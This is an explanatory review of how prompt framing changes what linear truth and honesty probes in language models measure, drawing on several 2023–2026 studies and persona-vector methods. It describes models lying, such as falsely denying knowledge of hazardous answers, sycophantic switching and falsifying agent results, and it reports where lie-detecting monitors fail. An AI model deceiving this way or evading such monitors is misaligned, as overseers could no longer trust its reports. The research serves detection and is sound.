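# How prompt framing affects probing results for concepts in language models

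## What probes measure and the ways of eliciting a concept

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers have built probes for emotion, risk and morality, and much work concerns truth and deception, because a probe that separates true statements from false ones might serve as a lie detector. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes linear probes as the lie detectors that need the least computation. They take one dot product per response, need no second run of the model, and may detect a lie that leaves no trace in the transcript.

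Prompt framing is everything in the prompt around a statement. The statement may stand alone, follow a question about whether it is correct, or be spoken by a character the model is playing. The model's activations depend on the framing as well as the statement, so a probe trained under one framing may measure something else under another. Researchers can't detect this from the probe's accuracy on its training data.

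### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token position has a vector of numbers called its activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence yields 320 vectors. A probe typically uses one of these vectors, or an average over several positions in one layer.

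In these models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the final token can combine information from the whole statement. Poulis and colleagues therefore take their activations at the final token, which for a plain statement is the full stop.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) support that choice with an experiment in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled example statements followed by the claim that Chicago is in Canada, then ran the same prompt with Toronto instead of Chicago. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time, and measured how far the output moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Copying had an effect at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, where the verdict forms. It also had an effect at the statement's last word and full stop, where Marks and Tegmark hypothesise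 that the model stores the statement's truth. For longer answers, many researchers average activations instead. Al Zami and colleagues, for example, take the mean over all tokens of the response.

Probing results also depend on the layer, so a result from a single layer may hold only for that layer. Poulis and colleagues could separate true from false statements about cities almost perfectly in early to middle layers, while true and false arithmetic statements became separable in much later layers.

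### Two ways to fit a probe

A linear probe multiplies the activation h by a vector of weights w and adds up the products. That sum, w · h, is the score. In logistic regression, training looks for the weights that make the known labels as probable as possible. In the version Poulis and colleagues use, with μ the average activation in the training set,

p(true | h) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

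The vector w is the probe's direction. In this literature, a "truth direction" is usually just a vector of this kind, fitted to statements labeled true or false.

The difference of means needs no optimisation. One averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

d = μ_true − μ_false, score(h) = d · h.

The same formula works when the two groups are roles instead of statements. Al Zami and colleagues average the model's activations for each role it plays, then subtract the mean of the honest roles from the mean of the deceptive ones.

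*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the difference of means and logistic regression in different families, because the first assumes a certain geometry of true and false activations, while the second only maximises the probability of the labels. The two methods find different directions when another feature, such as topic, varies in the data along a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression then classifies better by tilting its weight vector w away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. The difference of means can keep the truth direction in that case, but it classifies less accurately. For new data of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark recover the accuracy by scoring each activation h with dᵀΣ⁻¹h, where d is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance of the activations within the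 two classes.

The method used to fit a probe affects what one can conclude from it. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used several methods to find a direction for the pleasantness of a scenario. Logistic regression classified best, but steering with its direction (adding it to the activations to see whether the output changes) had little or no effect. The difference of means did best across all their tests combined.

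Linear probes are useful because a more flexible classifier could learn to compute the concept from other information in the activations, and its success would then reflect the classifier more than the model. A linear probe can detect only what already lies along a line in activation space, though that may not be the intended concept.

### AUROC, cosine similarity and transfer

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. For example, if three true statements score 5, 3 and 1, and two false ones score 4 and 0, the probe orders four of the six true-false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.67.

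At an AUROC of 0.5, a probe's scores rank the two classes no better than chance. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank them in the wrong order. A probe with an AUROC of 0 separates the classes perfectly but in reverse, so it must have found a property that correlates positively with the label in the training data and negatively in the test data. Al Zami and colleagues examined answers in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although tests have shown that it knows. A standard probe, trained on honest and dishonest instructions, ranked these lies against honest answers with an AUROC of 0.12. A direction from role-play, read at the same layer, had an AUROC of 0.148.

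AUROC measures how well a probe ranks lies above honest responses, regardless of the threshold between them, but a monitor's performance in use depends on that threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests a probe that detects falsification by tool-using agents with an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold is set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe catches 56.8% of the falsifying runs, and at 1% it catches 18.9%. Al Zami and colleagues found a more extreme gap at the middle layer of Llama, where the standard recipe ranked false denials of knowledge well but flagged none of them at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

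A score of 0.5 is not always the right baseline either. Activations vary much more along some directions than along others, and an arbitrary vector can rank a small dataset well by luck. Al Zami and colleagues therefore score 1,000 random directions on the same answers and compare each of their own results with the central 95% of the random scores.

To compare two probes directly, researchers compute the cosine similarity of their directions,

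cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. In 4,096 dimensions two random directions have a cosine very near 0 (typically about 0.016 in size), so a value of 0.3 is a real resemblance.

A low cosine is harder to interpret. Two probes may differ only along directions in which the activations hardly vary, and then they rank the statements alike in spite of it. A weighted cosine corrects for this:

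(uᵀΣv) / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv)),

with Σ now the covariance of the activations on the data in question. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that this quantity predicts how well a probe generalises almost linearly (R² of at least 0.95). The follow-up *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) shows the pattern of AUROCs across pairs of truthfulness datasets mirrored nearly entry for entry in the weighted cosines. Many studies of framing report only the plain cosine, and a near-zero value there does not establish that two probes disagree about the data.

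Transfer answers that more directly. One trains a probe on one dataset or framing and measures its AUROC on another.

### Passive reading, judgement and role

Experimenters elicit a concept in three main ways. The simplest is passive reading, in which the model receives only a statement. Poulis and colleagues, for example, use bare sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." Marks and Tegmark also train their probes this way, leaving out the labelled examples they use in their copying experiment so that nothing primes the model to evaluate truth. If true and false statements still separate, the model computes something related to truth even when no task requires it.

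A judgement framing adds the task of judging whether the statement is correct. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. The final token is then the colon, where the model is about to answer, so a probe there may pick up the coming "yes" or "no" as well as whatever the model computed about Paris.

In a role framing, the experimenter tells the model to speak as a character or show a trait, and takes the activations from its answer. Zou and colleagues wrote early and widely copied versions of both judgement and role framings. They distinguished *concepts*, such as truthfulness, from *functions*, such as honesty, and used a separate template for each.

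The template for truthfulness begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer:", then gives a question and an answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The activation comes from the last token, just before the model would complete the sentence. Zou and colleagues intended this to elicit declarative knowledge, which is what the model can tell about a text. They found that showing a text alone did not guarantee a clear response. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the corresponding template from their data on pleasant and unpleasant scenarios. To find the direction, they took the differences between the activations of paired texts and used principal component analysis, which picks the line along which those differences vary most. They used labels only to choose the layer and to determine which end of the line meant more of the concept.

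The template for honesty is an instruction to act: "Pretend you're <an honest/a dishonest> person making statements about the world." Zou and colleagues place a statement after it in the model's turn and collect activations from the statement's tokens. They meant this to capture procedural knowledge, a process the model carries out for every token it generates. They use "truthful" for a model that avoids asserting falsehoods and "honest" for one that asserts what it thinks is true, so an honest model can be wrong.

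In the honesty template, the statements in the model's turn were prefilled, and all of them were true. Each statement appears once after the honest instruction and once after the dishonest one, so truth does not vary between the two classes. The direction can therefore only reflect the instruction or whether the statement complies with it. It distinguished new examples of the two instructions with over 90% accuracy, which shows that the activations contain information about the instruction, but it is unclear whether they also represent anything one would call honesty.

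Zou and colleagues did go further. They applied the direction to scenarios in which the model had an incentive to lie and no instruction to do so, and saw a clear contrast between an honest and a dishonest answer. That evidence consists of a few displayed cases, and the detector also responded where the model merely wrote about the consequences of lying. (A later test on role-played answers, by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that this type of probe separates them fairly well, though less well once true and false answers share a prompt.)

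The same pairing appears in their work on morality, where one template tells the model to consider the acceptability of an action and another tells it to pretend to be a highly moral or immoral person. The role template was better for tracking the model's own inclination to act immorally. So the researchers never expected both templates to yield the same direction. People began to expect this later, when they started using "truth" or "honesty" for any direction found with either template.

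Later role-based studies mostly let the model write its own answers. Al Zami and colleagues had the model answer 30 questions in each role and kept only the answers that a second model judged clearly in role. The persona-vector method does something similar for character traits. These on-policy answers are more natural than prefilled ones, but their wording changes along with the instruction. A role-based probe gets its two classes by changing the prompt, whereas passive reading and judgement framings keep the prompt fixed and vary the statement.

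### How a perfect probe can reverse

A toy model with two dimensions is enough to show what can go wrong. Let axis 1 be truth and axis 2 compliance with the prompt. In training, the prompt asks for correct answers, so true answers are also compliant ones. They lie at (1, 2) and false answers at (−1, −2). The difference of means is

d = (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4).

Now the model plays a role that demands falsehoods. Truth keeps its place on axis 1, and compliance changes sides.

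| Answer | Activation | Score with d = (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Training, true | (1, 2) | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Training, false | (−1, −2) | −2 − 8 = −10 |
| Role, true | (1, −2) | 2 − 8 = −6 |
| Role, false | (−1, 2) | −2 + 8 = 6 |

The AUROC drops from 1 to 0, even though truth is represented as clearly in the role as before. A probe along axis 1 alone would have been right in all four cases, but the training data gave no reason to prefer it, because both directions score perfectly there. Logistic regression does not fix this, because with these points it converges on the same direction as the difference of means.

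The damage depends on the relative size of the truth and compliance features. If true answers lie at (t, c) in training and at (t, −c) in the role, with false answers at the opposite points, the role's true answers score 2(t² − c²). The probe therefore still ranks true answers above false ones when truth is the larger feature, though by a narrower gap, and reverses the ranking when compliance is larger.

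The same happens with directions. The difference of means is (2, −4) inside the role and (2, 4) outside it, and the cosine between them is −0.6. Someone who saw only that cosine might conclude that the model represents truth in opposite ways in the two settings, which is false here by construction. Pooling both settings gives (2, 0), which lies along the truth axis.

A role can also do milder harm. Suppose it moves every training point by (0, 5) and changes nothing else. Each score rises by 20 and the AUROC stays at 1, but with a threshold of 0, the probe now classifies every answer as true.

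The same arithmetic occurs in real models even without a role in the prompt. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace. One direction in it points from false to true for all statements, while another points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative city statements and tested them on sentences with "not". The AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. By the middle layers, such probes worked well on negations, as the general truth direction became stronger than the one that depends on negation.

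### What a truth probe might be tracking

In the toy model, compliance is the only property that can be confused with truth. In a real prompt, several properties can correlate with truth during training but diverge from it later. For example, von Klinski and colleagues tell the model that it is a staunch flat-earther and ask whether the Earth is a round globe. The last column shows which answer a probe for each property would rank higher.

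| Candidate | What it consists in | Ranked higher for the flat-earther |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The answer agrees with the facts | "Round" |
| Default belief | The answer agrees with what the model consistently says as the ordinary assistant, with no incentive to lie | "Round" |
| The character's belief | The answer agrees with what the character holds | "Flat" |
| Likelihood | The model gives the answer a high probability after this prompt | "Flat" |
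| Compliance | The answer does what the prompt demands | "Flat" |
| Surface form | The answer or prompt has certain words, a negation, a certain format | Depends on the training data |

Truth and default belief differ only on questions that the ordinary assistant consistently gets wrong. Von Klinski and colleagues sample five answers to each question under a plain assistant prompt and discard the question if the assistant disagrees with the facts. This makes sense for studying falsehoods the model could have avoided, but it means their data cannot be used to distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for default belief.

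The next three rows of the table classify the flat-earther's statement the same way, so separating them requires specially built prompts. To isolate the character's belief, von Klinski and colleagues describe a persona who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not say so, and they don't instruct the model to voice that belief. To isolate likelihood, they show the model earlier questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, after which it assigns a higher probability to a wrong answer than to the right one. To isolate compliance, they ask the model to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, so that "(13)" is correct but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it.

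A model can also assign higher probability to false plain statements than to true ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between truth and log probability was 0.85 on their affirmative city statements and −0.63 on the negated ones.

Of the things a probe might measure, surface form is the least interesting and perhaps the easiest to overlook. In the dataset on hazardous questions, 125 of Llama's 139 lies deny knowing the answer. Al Zami and colleagues found that checking whether a reply denies knowledge detects lies in this dataset with an AUROC of 0.916, without using any activations. They therefore also scored only the replies that consist of exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 are lies and 112 are honest. The wording of these replies can't help a probe tell the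 lies from the honest replies, though the questions before them still differ.

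## Reading a statement compared with being asked to judge it

The most direct test of framing keeps a statement fixed and adds a request to judge it. Poulis and colleagues did this with four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. They trained a separate logistic regression probe for every task, framing and layer, using 70% of the statements for training and the rest for testing. Schouten and colleagues had shown in 2025 that a premise placed before a statement can change how a probe classifies it. The request that Poulis and colleagues add contains no information about the world, so any change must come from the request itself or from the extra words used to make it.

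### The tasks and the templates

The statements fall into three groups, with 1,000 to 2,000 statements per task, half of them true.

| Group | What varies within it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual retrieval | One fact, one negated fact, or two facts joined by "and" | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." |
| Counting | Two, five or six listed cities to check against one or two countries | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." |
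| Arithmetic | One, two or three operations | "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48." |

False equations miss the right result by at most 10, so the model can't dismiss them at a glance.

Besides the bare statement and "Is the following correct?", Poulis and colleagues used three other instructions. One asks whether the statement is TRUE or FALSE, another asks whether the model can evaluate its truthfulness, and the third is worded for arithmetic. All four instructed prompts end in "Answer:".

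### Nearly perpendicular directions

The passive and judgement directions in Llama-3.1-8B are almost perpendicular for factual retrieval. For arithmetic and counting, they are also dissimilar in the early and middle layers but become more similar in the last layers.

Probe directions from differently worded instructions align closely, even though the templates call for different replies. One template asks for "TRUE" or "FALSE" and another for "yes" or "no", so the probes can't simply be detecting the specific word the model is about to produce. They could still be detecting whether that word will be affirmative.

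The judgement prompt adds a request, but it is also longer than the passive prompt, and its last token is a colon instead of a full stop. Poulis and colleagues therefore built several control prompts and compared the direction from each with the passive direction.

| Before the statement | After the statement | Similarity to the passive direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | Nothing | High |
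| "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Low in most layers |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" or "Answer." | Lower still |

Replacing the colon in "Answer:" with a full stop hardly changes the direction, so the identity of the last token doesn't explain the result. Removing "Answer:" makes a large difference. The probe is then applied at the statement's own full stop, and the direction stays close to the passive one even though the question appears earlier in the prompt.

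Much of the difference between the two framings therefore comes from the cue after the statement. The controls fit a simpler account than a change in how the model represents truth when asked to judge a statement. In this account, the directions differ because the probe reads the model at the end of a sentence in passive reading and just before a reply in the judgement framing. The question still has some effect, since the direction moves further from the passive one when the words before the statement ask for a judgement than when they are nonsense of the same length.

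### Transfer between framings and between tasks

Poulis and colleagues also applied the passive probes to activations from the judgement framing. The arithmetic probes lost only some accuracy. They lost the most on single-operation equations at layer 12, where even the original probe had an AUROC of only about 0.65. For single facts and negated facts, performance dropped sharply at particular layers. The counting probes did much worse under the judgement framing throughout. A passive probe may therefore work on judgement prompts at one layer and fail at another.

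Probes also generally transfer better between tasks when both the training and test prompts include instructions than when neither does. At layer 25, a passive probe trained on single-operation arithmetic separates true from false factual retrieval statements with a mean AUROC of 0.96, which leaves little room for improvement, and instructions raise this to 1.0. The gain is larger for probes trained on two operations, which transfer weakly to factual retrieval in passive reading but reach 0.96 with instructions. Probes trained on three operations also improve under most instructions. The exception is "Is the following correct?", under which the probe barely separates true from false statements even on its own task (AUROC 0.59).

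One plausible explanation is that the model is computing a verdict at the final token of any judgement prompt, whether the statement is about cities or sums. A probe that learned to read the verdict from equations could then also read it from geography. The control prompts partly support this. When an unrelated sentence replaces the question, transfer between tasks is similar to that in passive reading, even though "Answer:" is still there. So the improved transfer depends on the request, although the cue is enough to turn the direction.

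No instruction makes probes trained on factual retrieval work well on counting over longer lists. A probe trained on counting over two cities has an AUROC of 0.57 on five cities, while one trained on five cities reaches 0.82 on the same task. Poulis and colleagues suspect that the two-city task doesn't require counting, since the model only needs to check two separate facts. The benefit of instructions also differs between model families. In the Llama models it appears in transfer from arithmetic to factual retrieval, and in the Gemma models it is more pronounced from counting to factual retrieval. For some tasks, instructions make true and false statements separate at a later layer or lower the best AUROC.

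These results come from models with at most 9 billion parameters and a handful of wordings. Poulis and colleagues also didn't check what the models answered, so it is unclear whether the judgement probes track the correct label or the model's answer when the two differ.

### How perpendicular probes can agree

A passive probe can work on activations whose truth direction is almost perpendicular to it. Suppose that in passive reading, true statements lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). The judgement framing keeps the first coordinate the same and adds a large second coordinate for the coming verdict, so true statements now lie at (1, 10) and false ones at (−1, −10). The differences of means are (2, 0) and (2, 20), with a cosine of about 0.1, but the first coordinate still separates true statements from false ones.

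The passive probe still gives true statements a score of 2 and false ones −2 under the judgement framing, so it ranks every true statement above every false one. The judgement probe gives the same scores in passive reading, but if the second coordinate varies by ±1 for reasons unrelated to truth, the score moves by ±20, far more than the gap of 4 between true and false statements. Transfer between two probes can therefore be good in one direction and poor in the other, even though their cosine is the same both ways.

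Probes trained under two framings can track the same thing even if the cosine between their directions is near 0, and real activations leave plenty of room for this. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues found that the activations of Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100 of them. They also trained a probe on several kinds of truth at once, removed its direction from the activations and trained another probe on what was left. Repeating this gave five perpendicular directions, each of which separated true from false statements with high accuracy in every domain.

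Their follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, measured how misleading the plain cosine can be. Across pairs of truthfulness datasets, the plain cosine accounted for 44% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data accounted for 98%. Across general language benchmarks, the figures were 6% and 94%.

The paper also derives why the weighted version does so well. Let s be the distance between the average scores of the true and the false statements, measured in standard deviations of the scores within a class. If there are equally many of each and the scores are normally distributed within each class, then

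AUROC = Φ(s / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the best possible probe separates the test data very well, the weighted cosine between the transferred probe and that best probe is approximately

s / √(4 + s²).

The AUROC and the weighted cosine both depend only on s, and they level off in similar ways. The AUROC rises from 0.76 at s = 1 to 0.92 at s = 2, and the weighted cosine rises from 0.45 to 0.71. The relation is nearly linear for logistic regression but weaker for difference-of-means probes (R² of 0.79).

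Poulis and colleagues report the plain cosine, but an angle can arise without any loss of AUROC. Their strongest evidence that framing matters is therefore the drop in AUROC at certain layers.

### Negation and the choice of layer

The passive probes also have a weakness unrelated to instructions: in early layers, their predictions reverse on negated statements. At layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, where this reversal is already present, a probe trained on affirmative city statements is near-perfect on statements of that kind. Choosing a layer by accuracy on the training task could therefore easily lead to one where the probe's output depends on both truth and sentence form.

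Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance lies along each of the two directions in *Truth is Universal* across the model's layers. At layer 7, the direction that flips with negation accounts for about 38% and the general truth direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounts for about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction accounts for more. They conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of processing around layer 12, the layer the original study used, and doesn't hold throughout the model.

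This bears on a disagreement about why probes fail on negation. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. Transfer failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. It succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of that model. They take this as evidence that only more capable models have a consistent truth direction.

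The trend is clear, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success and examined only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, or 13 in the instruction-tuned version, which is close to where the two directions perform about equally well. Some of the model's failures may therefore reflect the choice of layer. The layer results for Llama-3.1-8B don't rule out an effect of capability across models, but they make it harder to interpret the failures as a fixed property of a model.

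### From statements to answers

People rarely give a language model bare facts about cities, so Bao and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on simple statements work on question answering. They used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and trained the probes on affirmative and negated statements together. They then tested the probes on 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, pairing each question once with the right answer and once with a wrong one.

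The prompt gives the question, the options and a line such as "Answer: B", but the model is not asked to judge whether B is correct. The letter appears where the model's own answer would go, so this changes both the format and the implied speaker.

The probes transferred to this format and generally did better when worked examples preceded the question. When Bao and colleagues made three of the five examples wrong, the results were nearly identical to those with five correct ones. They infer that the probe's score applies to the final answer, with the earlier answers serving as context. If the probe had tracked the general reliability of the text, the wrong examples should have lowered its scores. The test was at layer 12 of 32, though, and they note that earlier work found early layers insensitive to false examples, so later layers might give a different result.

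More surprisingly, probes trained on MMLU itself generally had a lower AUROC on MMLU than the probes trained on simple statements, so matching the format of the training data to the format of use doesn't guarantee a better probe. Simple statements may make better training data because the model almost certainly encodes the facts, whereas the label "true" on a hard exam question may not correspond to anything in the activations.

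In one experiment, Bao and colleagues had the model generate 20 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and kept those that the probe rated more likely true than false. This kept 80% of the answers and raised accuracy from 55% to 64%. These figures imply that the filter kept about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. The probe therefore helps distinguish the model's correct answers from its wrong ones, but most wrong answers still pass at this threshold.

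Most probes also worked on questions about a passage and summaries of an article, where an answer or summary counts as true if the text supports it. When the text is accurate, however, these tests can't show whether a probe detects agreement with the text or with the facts.

### Changing the surface of a statement

The studies so far change the text around a statement, but Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed the statement itself. They added typos or stray punctuation, reversed the clause order in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated the text into French and Spanish, or negated it. They tested ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma families.

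Perplexity, which is high when a model gives the tokens of a text low probability, was the measure of how unfamiliar each version was. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes separated the original simple statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96, and AUROC fell as perplexity rose. Translation was an exception, since it reduced separation considerably without raising perplexity. Negation had no effect on the trained probes.

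That last result is consistent with the reversal on negated statements because the two experiments test different things. Training a probe on one version and testing it unchanged on another shows whether the same direction still works. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version, which shows whether any direction still works. For negation, a good direction exists, but a probe trained only on affirmative statements doesn't find it. For typos and scrambled word order, even a new probe does worse, so poor transfer can't be the only problem.

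Haller and colleagues conclude that models store shallow knowledge, tied to familiar wording, but their own data give a reason for caution. Besides using probes, they gave the model a judgement prompt with six examples, asked whether a statement was correct or incorrect, and used the probability of the reply "correct" as the score. In Llama-3.1-8B, this score was somewhat more sensitive to unfamiliar text than the probes were (a slope of −0.64 against about −0.45). In Llama-3.1-70B, it was less sensitive, with a slope of −0.37 against −0.98 for the linear probe and −1.53 for a non-linear one.

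The largest model could therefore still tell true from false for many altered statements when asked, although probes at the end of the bare statement were becoming less able to. One possible cause is that noisy text takes more layers to process. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, so they would have missed truth that became readable only in later layers. Gemma-3-4B hardly degraded on the simple statements, with a slope of −0.07.

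They also didn't test natural paraphrases, which are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. Few users write in Yoda-style English, so the results are weak evidence of how much ordinary rewording would matter.

### Unsupervised probes and their templates

The dependence on templates is an older problem for probes trained without labels. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It presents each statement twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and trains a linear probe to give the two versions scores p⁺ and p⁻ between 0 and 1. For each pair, training minimises

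(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term of the loss makes the scores add up to 1, and the second rewards a confident choice between them. A probe for truth does well on both, but neither term refers to truth, and a probe that gives 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" also brings the loss to zero. Subtracting the average activation for each ending removes that solution, but it doesn't remove other properties that differ between the two versions, which depend partly on the template. Farquhar and colleagues criticised the method's reliability in 2023.

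A comparison on Llama-2-13b-chat suggests that the influence of the source material extends beyond CCS. The forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* describes about 1,500 probes trained with eight methods on 18 datasets from three research projects. The CCS project uses questions with two choices, another adds a request to consider correctness, and the third, by Marks and Tegmark, uses bare statements. Grouping the datasets by how well probes transferred between them produced clusters that matched the three projects.

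This looks like an effect of the template, but the projects also differ in subject matter and difficulty, so the comparison can't isolate the template's effect. Many probes still transferred between the clusters. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the test dataset. That measure is generous, since random guessing on a question with two answers would recover at least half of that accuracy.

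Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, returned to CCS with a test of consistency. Their concept is harmful versus safe claims, so the results bear on truth only by analogy. They paired statements such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and they also made pairs that differ by the word "not". Each statement again appears with "Yes" and with "No". Their contradiction index is

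p⁺(safe) · p⁺(harmful) + p⁻(safe) · p⁻(harmful),

which is high when the probe accepts both claims or rejects both. Scores of 0.92 for the safe claim and 0.14 for the harmful one, with complementary scores for "No", give an index of about 0.20. Scores of 0.85 and 0.88 give 0.77.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the index differed by only 0.073 on average between the dataset of pure negations and a mixed one that also contains reworded pairs. When Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", the index changed by 0.322. A probe that follows meaning should show this pattern, with a small change when the wording varies and a large one when the negation disappears. The first comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the mixed dataset also includes negated pairs. Even in these larger models, only 28% of layers separated harmful from safe claims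 with an accuracy of 0.75 or more, so most layers had little separation to test for consistency.

### Other people's statements and the model's own

Comparing passive reading with a judgement framing can show that a probe depends on the instruction, because the statement and its label stay the same. The comparison can't show what happens when the model itself says something false, because someone else wrote the statement. A model that reads "The city of Paris is in Australia" has no incentive to deceive, and if asked to judge the sentence, it follows the instruction by answering correctly. The model did generate the wrong TriviaQA answers itself, but the prompt gave it no incentive to lie.

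Ying and colleagues tested probes on sycophantic lies. They recorded a model's answers to science questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on true and false statements from one domain (facts, definitions, logic, fiction or ethics) transferred well to the others, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these lies. A probe trained on all the domains together, including the sycophantic answers, did well on every one, so information about the lies was linearly readable even though the probes trained only on statements had missed it.

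A frozen probe may fail on lies because its direction has stopped working, even though the model still represents the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends scoring one frozen direction across all conditions and reporting the results beside those of retrained probes before concluding that the representation has changed. Where labelled deceptive examples exist, it recommends training on both compliant and deceptive contexts. Even so, when a model gave its own answers in a game, truth probes didn't rank its actual lies consistently.

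## Directions taken from a model playing a role

Truth probes trained only on other people's statements barely detected the sycophantic lies in a model's own answers. Role framing starts from the model's answers instead. The best-known role-framing method, from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), computes a persona vector, which is a difference of means for a character trait. Anthropic mainly studied evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts) in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

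### How to extract a persona vector

The method starts from the name of a trait and a description of it. Most of the work after that is automatic.

1. A language model writes opposed pairs of system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it.
2. It also writes questions that give the trait a chance to show.
3. The model under study answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt.
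4. Another model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. The experimenter keeps only answers that clearly show it or clearly lack it.
5. For each remaining answer, the experimenter averages the activations at one layer over all the answer's tokens.
6. The experimenter averages the results on each side and subtracts one average from the other.

In symbols, if ā(y) is the average activation over the tokens of answer y, and P and N are the sets of answers that show and lack the trait,

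v = (1/|P|) Σ_{y∈P} ā(y) − (1/|N|) Σ_{y∈N} ā(y).

Papers apply the method differently. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses it on 240 traits with five pairs of prompts each, and keeps a trait only if at least ten pairs have scores 50 or more points apart. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses 20 questions for extraction and another 20 for evaluation. It studies base models, which continue a text instead of following instructions, so its prompts describe a man called Alex and the model continues a passage that begins "If Alex". In one pair, one prompt gives Alex "a chillingly clear intent: to cause harm" and the other describes him as following a strong ethical compass.

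*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of role-derived directions in this report. The study compares the relations between traits in a model with those in people's impressions of one another, using 77.4 million ratings of fictional characters. Each trait is a scale between two poles, such as joyful and miserable. For each pole, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct responded to ten scenarios as five characters, three times each, for a total of 150 answers before filtering. A judge kept answers scoring above 70 or below 30. Of 414 traits, 385 had enough usable scenarios and answers.

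The judge identifies only roughly which pole an answer expresses. On 100 responses, it agreed with human annotators 73% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 76% of the time.

Geng and colleagues also had to change the system prompt. When they gave the model only a trait word, it tended not to produce the answers they needed for negative traits, so they added a character, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being *cunning*". The names increased the number of usable answers but introduced a confounder. The characters are those whom people rated most extreme on the trait, so two traits that people associate with the same characters will also share names in their prompts. The directions for those traits could look alike for that reason alone.

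For 220 traits that worked both with and without character names, the correlation between human and model trait relations was 0.775 with the names and 0.635 without them, so most of the agreement doesn't seem to depend on the names.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that for some traits, the standard protocol can't extract a direction, but researchers can recover one by borrowing a persona vector from a related fine-tuned model. Extraction may therefore fail because the model won't write text that expresses the trait, even when its activations have a usable direction for it.

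Researchers can find directions without opposed prompts, too. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer questions as 406 fictional characters with numerical scores on the Big Five personality traits, then used linear regression to find directions that align with the scores. These directions also worked as probes.

### The instruction may leave a trace

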